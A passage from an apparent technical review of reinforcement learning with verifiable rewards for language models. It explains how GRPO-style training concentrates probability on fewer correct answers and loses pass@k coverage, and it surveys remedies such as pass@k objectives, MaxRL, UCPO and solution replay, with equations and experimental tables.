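| 90% | 88.3% and 1.7% (52:1) | 81.8% and 8.2% (10:1) |
| 99% | 98.4% and 0.6% (169:1) | 90% and 9% (10:1) |

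Under the plain gradient, B's probability rises slightly at first, while the model still has many wrong answers to replace, and then most of it shifts to A.

Both analyses use the same rewards, so they disagree about how an advantage changes the model. A real language model matches neither equation exactly, because it has no separate score for each complete answer and the same weights determine its probabilities for every answer to every problem.

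Variety can also disappear under the replicator equation, because each update uses only a small group of rollouts. If B happens to appear less often than its probability predicts, it is reinforced less, and the next group is sampled from a more uneven ratio of A to B. Nothing corrects the error, so the ratio drifts at random until one answer has almost all the probability. Population geneticists describe the spread of a neutral gene in the same way. Since the expected shares stay constant, the chance that an answer eventually takes over equals its starting share of the correct probability, which is 10 in 11 for A and 1 in 11 for B. Larger batches slow the drift but do not stop it.

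### Correct answers missing from a group

Rare answers are also at a disadvantage because training can reinforce an answer only if it appears in a rollout. With groups of eight rollouts per problem, an answer with 2% probability appears in about 15% of groups, and one with 0.1% probability in fewer than 1%. Lochab and colleagues argue that an answer missing from the group loses probability as the sampled correct answers gain it, because the probabilities must add up to one.

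Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, show that this is not always true. They calculate the distribution that a single group's results favor when the model also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If answer i appears N_i times among G rollouts, with advantage A_i, its new probability is

π_i × e^(N_i A_i / (βG)) / Z′,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one. For an answer that does not appear, N_i is zero and the exponential is 1, so its probability is simply divided by Z′. It falls if Z′ is above 1 and rises if Z′ is below 1. A single training step moves the model only part of the way to this distribution, but in the same direction.

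The table applies the formula to three groups of eight rollouts, none of which contains B, with β = 1.

| The model's other answers | Rollouts in the group | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A 20%, one wrong answer 78% | 2 A, 6 wrong | 2.0% → 2.4% |
| A 20%, 78 wrong answers with 1% each | 2 A, 6 different wrong answers | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| A 78%, one wrong answer 20% | 6 A, 2 wrong | 2.0% → 1.5% |

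When the model keeps making the same mistake, training takes a lot of probability away from that mistake, and B gets some of it. When the model is already mostly right, or when its mistakes are all different, some of the probability that A gains comes from B. Missing answers like B therefore tend to lose the most probability on problems that the model already solves reliably.

Lochab and colleagues checked each stage of this process in a toy version of GRPO, where they could see every probability exactly. It had a short list of possible outputs, three of which were correct. The more common correct outputs appeared more often in the groups, as expected, and received larger total updates. The gap between common and rare correct outputs then widened until the correct output that started out most likely held nearly all the probability. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, one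 still took over, but chance determined which.

Fan and colleagues got the same result with a small classifier. For a Persian cat, the reward accepted both "Cat" and "Persian", and within 500 steps the classifier settled on one of the two labels in every setting they tried. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, also slowed it.

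Both toy models use a softmax over a few outputs, so they confirm the equations for that case but don't show how fast the same process runs in a language model. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of variety irreversible, which is slightly too strong, because an answer with a probability of 0.1% still appears in about one in 125 groups of eight samples. But a training run visits each problem only once per epoch, so the model would rarely get the chance to relearn that answer.

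### What a penalty for leaving the base model preserves

Some training runs subtract a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. The objective is then the expected reward minus β times the divergence. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, give the well-known solution. The best distribution is proportional to

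π_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. Two correct answers have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays as it was in the base model. In the running example with β = 0.25, A ends up at 85%, B at 8.5% and the wrong answers at 6%. B is still a tenth as common as A, but the model writes it four times as often as before. Fan and colleagues prove that no correct answer loses probability at this optimum.

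Nicolicioiu and colleagues also tried GRPO on a toy problem with 100 actions divided into four blocks, two of which earned a reward. With any positive β, the model kept using both rewarded blocks. This contradicts the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse happens regardless of KL penalties or entropy bonuses. Their equation holds only when the reward is the whole objective, and a penalty counteracts collapse. Weak regularization may still fail to prevent it. In a grid task with four equally good regions, Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on one of them even with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness.

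The protection has limits even in theory. It preserves the base model's ratios, so a method that accounts for one in a million of the base model's correct answers stays that rare. It also applies only to answers with exactly equal rewards. If a bonus for brevity gives answer A 0.05 more reward than answer B, the optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^(0.05/β). That factor is about 1.2 at β = 0.25 and about 150 at β = 0.01.

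In practice, many runs leave out the penalty, and those that include it use small groups and stop before reaching the optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty, because a model trained only briefly is still close to its base model. That fits the results of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, whose model lost more coverage the longer it trained.

### Methods with different success rates

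The analysis so far compares complete answers that are all correct. Methods also differ in how often they lead to a correct answer, because a model can start on a sound method and then make a mistake. Suppose a model uses method X in 60% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, and uses method Y in the other 40% and succeeds in 50%. Its overall success rate is 68%, so the average reward for attempts with X is 0.12 above the overall average, and for attempts with Y it is 0.18 below. Training then makes the model less likely to start with Y, even though Y works half the time.

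If the success rates of X and Y never changed, the model would get the highest reward by never using Y. Practice could make Y as reliable as X, and training would then stop favoring X. But as Y becomes rarer, the model gets less practice with it.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found a similar pattern in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution to a Countdown problem, so they could measure exactly what share a model finds. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model, with PPO and tested it on 150 new problems with a limit of 256 tokens. They also tested a public GRPO run that started from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 135 problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

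| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The pretrained model scored so low partly because fewer than 3% of its outputs had a valid format. PPO therefore widened the range of solutions at first, as the model learned the format, and narrowed it later. Even at step 275, the model solved more problems in 256 attempts than it had before training.

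Variety also fell on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. The average share of solutions it found for these problems dropped from 56.4% to 28.6%.

Most of the change was at the start of the solution. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a program and measured the probability the PPO model assigned to each token at steps 25 and 275. Up to the first arithmetic operator, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token, about a 90-fold drop in probability. After the operator, it fell by only 0.28.

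The model could often still finish solutions that it no longer started. It had used 28 opening moves at step 50 that never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings (the first number and operator), the model completed a valid solution 53% of the time at step 275, compared with 48% at step 50. The difference could be chance, but the result rules out a large loss of arithmetic skill. It also suggests that a rare method can disappear from a model's samples long before the model forgets how to use it.

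A Countdown solution is very short, so the first move determines much of what follows. Later steps matter more in longer mathematical solutions. Zhou and Li gave RLVR-trained models a first calculation that the base model had used but the trained model had not. The trained models then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500.

### From lost variety to lost coverage

Concentrating on fewer correct answers does not lower pass@k on the same problem, because pass@k depends only on p. In the plain-gradient example, B falls from 2% to 0.6% while p rises from 22% to 99%, so pass@k rises at every k.

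Zhou and Li describe a GSM8K problem on which RLVR made Qwen2.5-7B's solutions less varied. A baker ends up with 110 cookies, and the solver has to find how many he baked the year before. Before RLVR, the model gave 59 correct answers in 64 attempts, and ten of those worked backwards from the 110 cookies. After RLVR, none of the 64 attempts worked backwards, and 53 set up the same kind of equation. The trained model still solved the problem without working backwards.

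The same can be true of a whole benchmark. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with 64 samples per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens. The last column gives the share of solutions with a distinct sequence of calculations.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Distinct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 37.9% | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 44.4% |
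| OLMo-3 7B before RLVR | 50.8% | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| OLMo-3 7B after RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 76.3% |

The Qwen model lost much of its variety but no coverage at this budget. OLMo-3, which had gone through two stages of fine-tuning before RLVR, kept nearly all its variety and gained coverage. OLMo-3's result shows that RLVR can raise accuracy without a large loss of variety. The comparison does not establish that the earlier fine-tuning explains the difference between the two models, because they also differ in their training data and much else.

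Coverage can fall only if the chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, falls on at least some problems. This probably happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so a change that favors one method on the training problems also favors it on problems where that method fails.

Suppose a model starts with method Y in 10% of its attempts, and training reduces this to 0.1% on every problem. On a problem where X and Y both succeed half the time, p stays at 50%. On a problem where only Y works, p falls from 5% to 0.05%, and pass@100 drops from 99% to 5%. Even if such a problem is in the training set, GRPO will do little to bring Y back, because most groups will contain only failures and so produce no training signal.

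Two of the experiments described earlier support this explanation. The model that Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained on MATH problems could no longer solve 152 problems from other benchmarks. None of those were in its training, so the loss must have spread from the problems that were. The Countdown results also come from new problems. Between steps 50 and 275, the PPO model lost the ability to solve 33 problems, and it failed to recover any of them even with 2,048 samples each. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable first move into the model's own failed attempts at these problems, it completed a valid solution 17.6% of the time, so on at least some of them it had failed because it didn't find a workable start.

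Fan and colleagues offer a theory of how the loss of variety spreads from one problem to related ones. They assume that an update that helps a correct answer to one problem also tends to help correct answers to related problems. If the update boosts an answer to a related problem that appeared in the training group much more than one that did not, the second answer becomes less likely.

To test this, they trained their classifier only on Persian cats and measured how it labeled Siamese cats. The probability of labeling a Siamese correctly as "Siamese" fell, and it fell faster when the two breeds shared more features. Larger groups made this drop worse, although they had delayed the collapse on Persians.

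The test shows that training on one input can suppress a label on another, but it is weak evidence about coverage. Some of the lost probability may have gone to "cat", which is also a correct label for a Siamese. The classifier also has only a few features, and a language model may be better at distinguishing between different problems.

Shared weights are also central to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which studies models that reward themselves, for example for agreeing with their own majority answer. In its mathematical model, adding training problems slows the sharpening on each problem but not the growth of a tendency that all the problems share. In the experiments, removing this shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The paper also describes a second kind of coupling that protects against collapse. These results establish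 that links between problems can drive a collapse, but a self-rewarding model can reinforce wrong answers that a reliable verifier would reject. A similar experiment with a verifier would test the explanation for lost coverage more directly.

### Token entropy as a warning sign

Researchers often monitor variety during training with token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At one position, the entropy is −Σ π(v) log π(v), where π(v) is the probability of token v and the sum is over all tokens. It is 0.69 when two tokens have a 50% chance each, 0.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%, and zero when the model is certain. Researchers usually log the average over all positions in the sampled answers. In many runs this average drops sharply early on, which they call entropy collapse.

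Cui and colleagues explained the drop in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). If an update changes the score of token v by a small amount Δz(v), the entropy at that position changes by approximately

−Cov(log π(v), Δz(v)),

where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. It is positive when the update mostly raises the scores of tokens that are already probable, and the entropy then falls. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%. Raising the first token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.500 to 0.478, while raising the second token's score by the same amount increases it to 0.522. Rewarding a surprising choice therefore adds entropy, but a model mostly samples choices it already favors, so most of the reinforcement goes to them.

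Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the formula on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained with several RLVR algorithms. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints, with a median error of about 13%. It follows from calculus for small changes, so the good fit mainly confirms that the changes were small enough for the formula to apply. The formula does not explain why training changed the scores as it did.

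Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, identify tokens with positive advantages (those in above-average rollouts) as the main cause of entropy collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied the clipping rule, which normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in one round of updates. This rule restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% cannot reach it. Raising the limit to 28% prevented the collapse and increased entropy. The rule also limits how far an update can lower a token's probability, and loosening that limit to 28% made the collapse worse.

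Reinforcing correct rollouts lowers entropy mainly because most of their tokens were already probable. Reinforcing the rare tokens in those rollouts raises entropy when the clipping rule allows their probabilities to grow. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy fell faster with several updates per batch, and that less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy.

When Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended above that of the ordinary run. The improvement therefore did not require entropy to fall. But the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from −0.32 to 0.59 across benchmarks, so entropy is a poor guide to a model's coverage unless one knows the task.

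Yu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared six algorithms. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, almost the same as with GRPO (71.8%). With 64 samples, however, the GTPO model solved 89.6% of the problems, compared with 93.0% for GRPO and 94.8% for the model before training. GTPO's coverage was the lowest of any algorithm with a reported result.

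One reason for the mismatch is that average entropy combines the entropy of correct answers with that of wrong ones, weighted by how often each occurs. In all 12 trained models for which Yu and colleagues report this comparison, wrong answers had the higher entropy. If entropy is 0.2 for correct answers and 0.4 for wrong ones, raising the share of correct answers from 30% to 70% lowers the average from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind of answer has become less varied.

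Higher entropy can also reflect new wording rather than a new method. Lochab and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that adds an entropy bonus. They measured variety by the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not appear in the model's other correct solutions. This share averaged 0.182 for ordinary GRPO and 0.154 with the bonus. Yet for all three models they trained, the bonus version had a slightly higher average pass@64 (the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts) over five benchmarks.

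Yu and colleagues therefore grouped sound solutions by strategy and calculated how many strategies each model effectively used, giving less weight to rare ones. After training, the models kept 84% to 99.9% of their original number. Those that kept more strategies generally had higher pass@64 on MATH-500, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for six 3B models and 1.0 for five 7B models. This evidence is modest because there were few models and only one run of each. Apart from GTPO, the 3B models' pass@64 scores also differed by less than three percentage points.

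## Can the training objective be changed to keep coverage?

Several changes to the training objective reduce the loss of coverage, and at least two have produced models that match or beat their base models at large k. Standard training maximizes pass@1, so the most direct change is to maximize pass@k instead.

### Training for success in k attempts

For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

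gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p.

The pass@k objective therefore pushes the model in the same direction as standard training on any single problem, but the strength of the push depends on p, the probability that one attempt succeeds. Raising p helps each of the k attempts, but an attempt's success changes the result only if the other k − 1 attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). The push is therefore k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as strong as in standard training. For k = 8, this factor is about 7.5 at p = 0.01, 0.66 at p = 0.3 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. The objective thus gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves and less to problems it often solves. Because it depends only on p, it does not favor one correct answer to a problem over another.

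The trainer has to estimate this gradient from a group of rollouts. A simple method is to reward all the rollouts in a set of k if any of them is correct. The drawback, which *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls "hitchhiking", is that wrong rollouts are rewarded when they share a set with a correct one. With p = 0.1 and k = 8, this happens to a wrong rollout 52% of the time. The errors average out over many updates, but they make each update noisy.

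Their own method draws n rollouts, with n at least k, and gives wrong ones no weight. If c rollouts are correct, each of those gets the weight

k × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1).

The fraction is the chance that k − 1 rollouts picked at random from the other n − 1 are all wrong. Excluding the rollout being weighted makes the estimate unbiased. With 16 rollouts and k = 8, a single correct rollout gets a weight of 8. Two correct rollouts get 4.3 each, four get 0.98 each and eight get 0.01 each, while ten or more get a weight of zero. If n equals k, a correct rollout gets a nonzero weight only when it is the only correct one, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least 2k rollouts.

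They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition problems for ten epochs with 16 rollouts per problem. The team method got worse as k rose from 2 to 8. Their own method generally did best when training and testing used the same k. On AIME 2024, for example, training with k = 1 gave the highest pass@1 and training with k = 8 gave the highest pass@8.

The max@k objective extends pass@k to rewards that are not simply right or wrong. It is the expected highest reward among k samples. A model that always earns 6 points has a higher average than one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, but its max@2 is lower (6 versus 7.5). For right-or-wrong rewards, max@k is the same as pass@k.

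Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, reduce the noise further by also pushing wrong answers down. Their method, MaxPO, takes the average best reward over groups of k that include a rollout and subtracts the average best reward over groups of k that exclude it. For example, if k is 2 and one of four rollouts is correct, every pair that includes the correct rollout succeeds and every pair that excludes it fails, so the correct rollout's advantage is 1 − 0 = +1. Each wrong rollout gets 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, because one of the three pairs that include it succeeds and two of the three that exclude it do. The four advantages add up to zero. PKPO, an earlier estimator by Walder and Karkhanis, would give +1 to the correct rollout and zero to the rest.

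Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and drew 1,024 samples per test problem. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO's pass@256 was 2.4% above PKPO's on the Llama model and 5.2% above it on the Qwen model. GRPO's pass@k was competitive with MaxPO's at very small k, but MaxPO's was higher at larger k. On the Llama model, an approximate measure of gradient noise was 77% lower for MaxPO than for PKPO at the end of training.

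### Why single-attempt accuracy can fall

On any single problem, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, so training for pass@k can lower average pass@1 only because all problems share the model's weights. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens. It gives each problem an agreement score, which is the inner product of that problem's gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all problems. If the score is negative, a small update along that problem's gradient helps the problem but lowers average pass@1.

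Their proposition says that the inner product of the pass@k and pass@1 gradients is the average of each problem's pass@k weight times its agreement score. This equals

(average weight) × (length of the pass@1 gradient)² + covariance of weight and agreement.

The first term is never negative, so the two gradients conflict exactly when the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than that term. This requires some problems to have negative agreement and pass@k to give those problems enough extra weight.

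Suppose 80% of problems are easy (p = 0.5) and 20% are hard (p = 0.01), and any update that helps one kind harms the other equally. Taking the easy problems' direction as positive, the pass@1 gradient is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Pass@8 weights the easy problems by 0.06 and the hard ones by 7.5, so its gradient is 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 7.5, or about −1.4. Training for pass@8 therefore makes the model worse at the easy problems and lowers its average accuracy. In this example, the conflict appears only when k is at least 4. Barakat and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists whenever the gradients are bounded and the strongly conflicting problems all have a lower p than the rest, with a gap between the two groups. They add that real problems may not divide so clearly.

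Researchers looked for conflict in real models by measuring gradients in the final hidden layer of two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on MATH problems. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, they kept 464 easy problems, with p above 0.85, and 86 hard ones, with p below 0.10. The hard problems mostly had negative agreement, and the pass@k weights made the overall inner product negative. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version gave the same result with only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty probably made the conflict look stronger than it would be in an ordinary training set.

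Barakat and colleagues give more direct evidence from a training experiment. In five runs, each on 2,000 MATH problems, they trained small added weight matrices (LoRA adapters) in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximize pass@8. They tested on MATH-500 with 32 samples per problem. The cosine in the table is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and negative when they conflict.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the gradients |
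|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.7 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.4, each with a 95% margin of error of about half a point. The starting model was already well trained on mathematics, so it had little easy improvement left to offset the conflict between the two measures. A weaker model could improve on both at first.

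### Maximizing the logarithm of p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which Tajwar and colleagues released in February 2026, proposes maximizing the average of log p instead of the average of p. This also favors hard problems, but it never gives up on the easier ones. The logarithm expands into an infinite series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, the gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. The 1/k in each term cancels the k in the pass@k weight, so a problem's total weight is

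1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The new method, MaxRL, keeps more terms by averaging the gradient over only the correct rollouts, whereas standard training divides by the total number of rollouts. With N rollouts, this gives an unbiased estimate of the first N terms. The practical version also subtracts a baseline and skips groups in which every rollout failed, which leaves N − 1 terms.

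In code, MaxRL differs from GRPO only in dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts is correct, it gets an advantage of +7 and the others get −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. If seven of eight are correct, they get +0.14 each and the wrong one gets −1, compared with +0.38 and −2.65 in GRPO.

The table shows the average weight each objective puts on a problem. The GRPO values follow from the identity Bay and Yearick proved. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale.

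| Success probability p | Standard | GRPO, 16 rollouts | pass@8 | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | Exact log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | ~0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO gives a problem that the model solves 1% of the time about twice the weight of one it solves half the time. For the same two problems, the ratio is seven under MaxRL and about 120 under pass@8. GRPO also gives more weight to a problem that the model solves 90% of the time than to one it solves half the time. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to GRPO's loss of coverage when the training set contains many easy problems.

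MaxRL makes no update when no rollout succeeds. For a problem with success rate p = 0.001, 98% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success. MaxRL gives this problem an average weight of about 15, whereas the exact log p objective would give it a weight of 1,000. With N rollouts per group, the weight cannot exceed N − 1, so very hard problems need larger groups.

Tajwar and colleagues tested the method in four settings:

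- On ImageNet image classification, where a trainer can maximize log p exactly, MaxRL came close to the exact method when it had enough rollouts. Standard reinforcement learning made little progress from its low starting accuracy.
- On a million computer-generated mazes, a 3-million-parameter model trained with MaxRL and 16 rollouts per maze beat GRPO with 128 rollouts at every k tested.
- On GSM8K, they trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for up to 50 epochs. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about ten epochs and lost much of its coverage. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook it at around epoch 30, and its pass@k stayed above the base model's for much of the run.
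- For a larger test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem.

The Qwen3 runs are the most relevant to ordinary RLVR. Across AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or higher than GRPO's. At large k, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same pass@k.

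In principle, the conflict between hard and easy problems can still affect MaxRL. The formula of Barakat and colleagues applies to any set of weights, and in the example with 80% easy problems, MaxRL's weights also give a negative result (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 14 = −1.2). MaxRL's good pass@1 scores suggest that hard and easy problems conflicted less in these training sets than in the example.

### Spreading probability among correct answers

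Weighting problems differently doesn't stop a common correct answer from displacing a rare one on the same problem. Lochab and colleagues address this with Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). Its objective is the log-probability of answering correctly minus a penalty for dividing that probability unevenly among the correct answers. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the correct answers and the model's distribution over them.

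In the resulting gradient, a correct answer's share of the push is

(1 − τ) × its share of the correct probability + τ × an equal share.

In the earlier example, two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 20% and 2%. B has one eleventh of the total probability of correct answers, so on average it gets 9% of the push under ordinary training. With τ = 0.5, it gets 30%. In practice, UCPO keeps the total advantage that GRPO gives to a group's correct rollouts but shifts some of it to the less probable ones. If a group of eight rollouts contains one A, one B and six incorrect answers, GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +1.73 each, while UCPO with τ = 0.5 gives A about +1.02 and B about +2.44.

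These probabilities belong to complete texts. An unusual wording of a common method can therefore look as rare as a new method.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems. The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and includes a version trained on a pass@k objective.

| Starting model | GRPO, pass@1 / pass@64 | Pass@k objective, pass@1 / pass@64 | UCPO, pass@1 / pass@64 |
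|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% / 74.8% | 35.1% / 77.9% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% / 79.7% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 47.6% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% / 68.4% | 28.8% / 71.1% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

The pass@k objective lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. UCPO lowered it by two points on the smallest model and barely at all on the others, and it had the highest pass@64 in all three cases. UCPO's correct solutions were also more varied, with an average of 21.5% of mathematical expressions unique to one solution, compared with 18.2% for GRPO. The largest single gain in pass@64, about 13 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, amounts to four problems.

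Inverse probability scaling, the method of Sinha and colleagues, instead divides each reward by how often that outcome appears in the group. If a group of eight contains five copies of A, one of B and two wrong answers, each copy of A gets a reward of 1/(5/8) = 1.6 and B gets 1/(1/8) = 8, so both answers receive 8 in total. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which is 2. A gets a negative advantage even though it is correct, because it already has more than an equal share. In theory, training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so that all correct answers are equally likely and wrong ones have zero probability.

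The method was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers that a program can list in full. The measure was the share of those valid answers that the model produced after training.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Find causal graphs that fit experimental results | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstruct 3D structures from a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
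| Find logical rules that fit genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The method needs groups large enough to estimate how common each outcome is. On the causal task, groups of four rollouts recovered only 17.6% of the valid answers, barely more than GRPO. Larger groups did better, but not consistently, because very rare outcomes can receive very large rewards unless the trainer caps them. The method also needs a way to tell solutions apart. On a mathematics problem with one right number, every correct rollout has the same final answer, so counting final answers would not preserve different ways of solving the problem.

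Both UCPO and inverse probability scaling can reinforce a rare answer only when it turns up in the current group. d'Aliberti and colleagues remove this limit in work from October 2026 by storing solutions and practicing them again. The method works as follows:

1. When a rollout contains a correct solution of a new kind, the trainer stores one copy of it for that problem.
2. At regular intervals, the trainer updates the model to make the stored solutions more probable, with equal weight on each.
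3. The usual training on new rollouts continues alongside.

The model therefore trains as much on a solution it found once as on one it finds often. The replay requires extra updates but no extra sampling.

They call the method Re:Max when added to MaxRL and Re:Dr when added to Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B with 16 new rollouts per problem. The five kinds of task included graph coloring, Countdown and short Python programs. For the 0.5B model, Re:Max's pass@8 was 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's, and it effectively used 1.9 times as many solutions. On average, it also beat UCPO and several other methods for preserving variety.

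Weighting the replayed solutions equally mattered most for variety. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model found them, results on graph coloring fell by about 0.6 solutions per problem and 6.6 points of pass@8. Averaged over all five tasks, however, correctness was about the same with either weighting.

A penalty for diverging from the base model could preserve as much variety as replay, but doing so usually lowered accuracy somewhat. The penalty did better than replay on the Python task and one other, where the base model's outputs were already varied. Replay, however, can preserve solutions that the base model rarely produced, provided that training finds them at least once.

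### Choosing what to learn from

Skipping updates that cannot increase coverage can also protect it. Chen and colleagues blamed the loss of coverage on continued training on problems the model already solves, and they tested three ways to skip such updates with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The simplest way to keep coverage is early stopping. Another is to skip problems that the model solves in most of its rollouts. The most elaborate is Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k. BBG first assumes that every value of p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, is equally likely. It updates this distribution with the number of successes in eight rollouts, then averages the pass@k weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), over the result. With k = 16, the paper's setting, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0. One success gives 2.1, two give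 0.66 and three give 0.19. BBG drops problems with four or more successes.

Chen and colleagues combined all three with W-RF, an existing method that gives more weight to wrong answers. A wrong rollout has a reward of −1, and a correct one has a reward of +0.3 instead of +1. As in their runs on problems with no correct rollouts, penalizing wrong answers frees probability for answers not yet sampled, and BBG can learn from groups in which every rollout failed.

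They used the same MATH training problems and 4,096-token limit as before. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, with OlympiadBench and Minerva averaged together.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench and Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5% / 96.2% | 26.5% / 79.7% | 7.4% / 53.3% |
| Standard RLVR, 20 epochs | 75.5% / 92.0% | 37.7% / 70.6% | 10.4% / 50.0% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5% / 94.4% | 38.7% / 75.8% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
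| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0% / 96.6% | 36.2% / 78.4% | 9.1% / 53.3% |
| W-RF, skipping problems with 6 or more successes in 8 | 73.6% / 96.0% | 36.5% / 79.0% | 9.7% / 53.3% |
| BBG with W-RF, 20 epochs | 75.6% / 96.6% | 37.1% / 79.8% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

On OlympiadBench and Minerva, standard training lowered coverage by nine points. Giving wrong answers more weight recovered more than half of that loss and gave the highest pass@1. Adding BBG recovered the rest but lowered pass@1 by 1.6 points.

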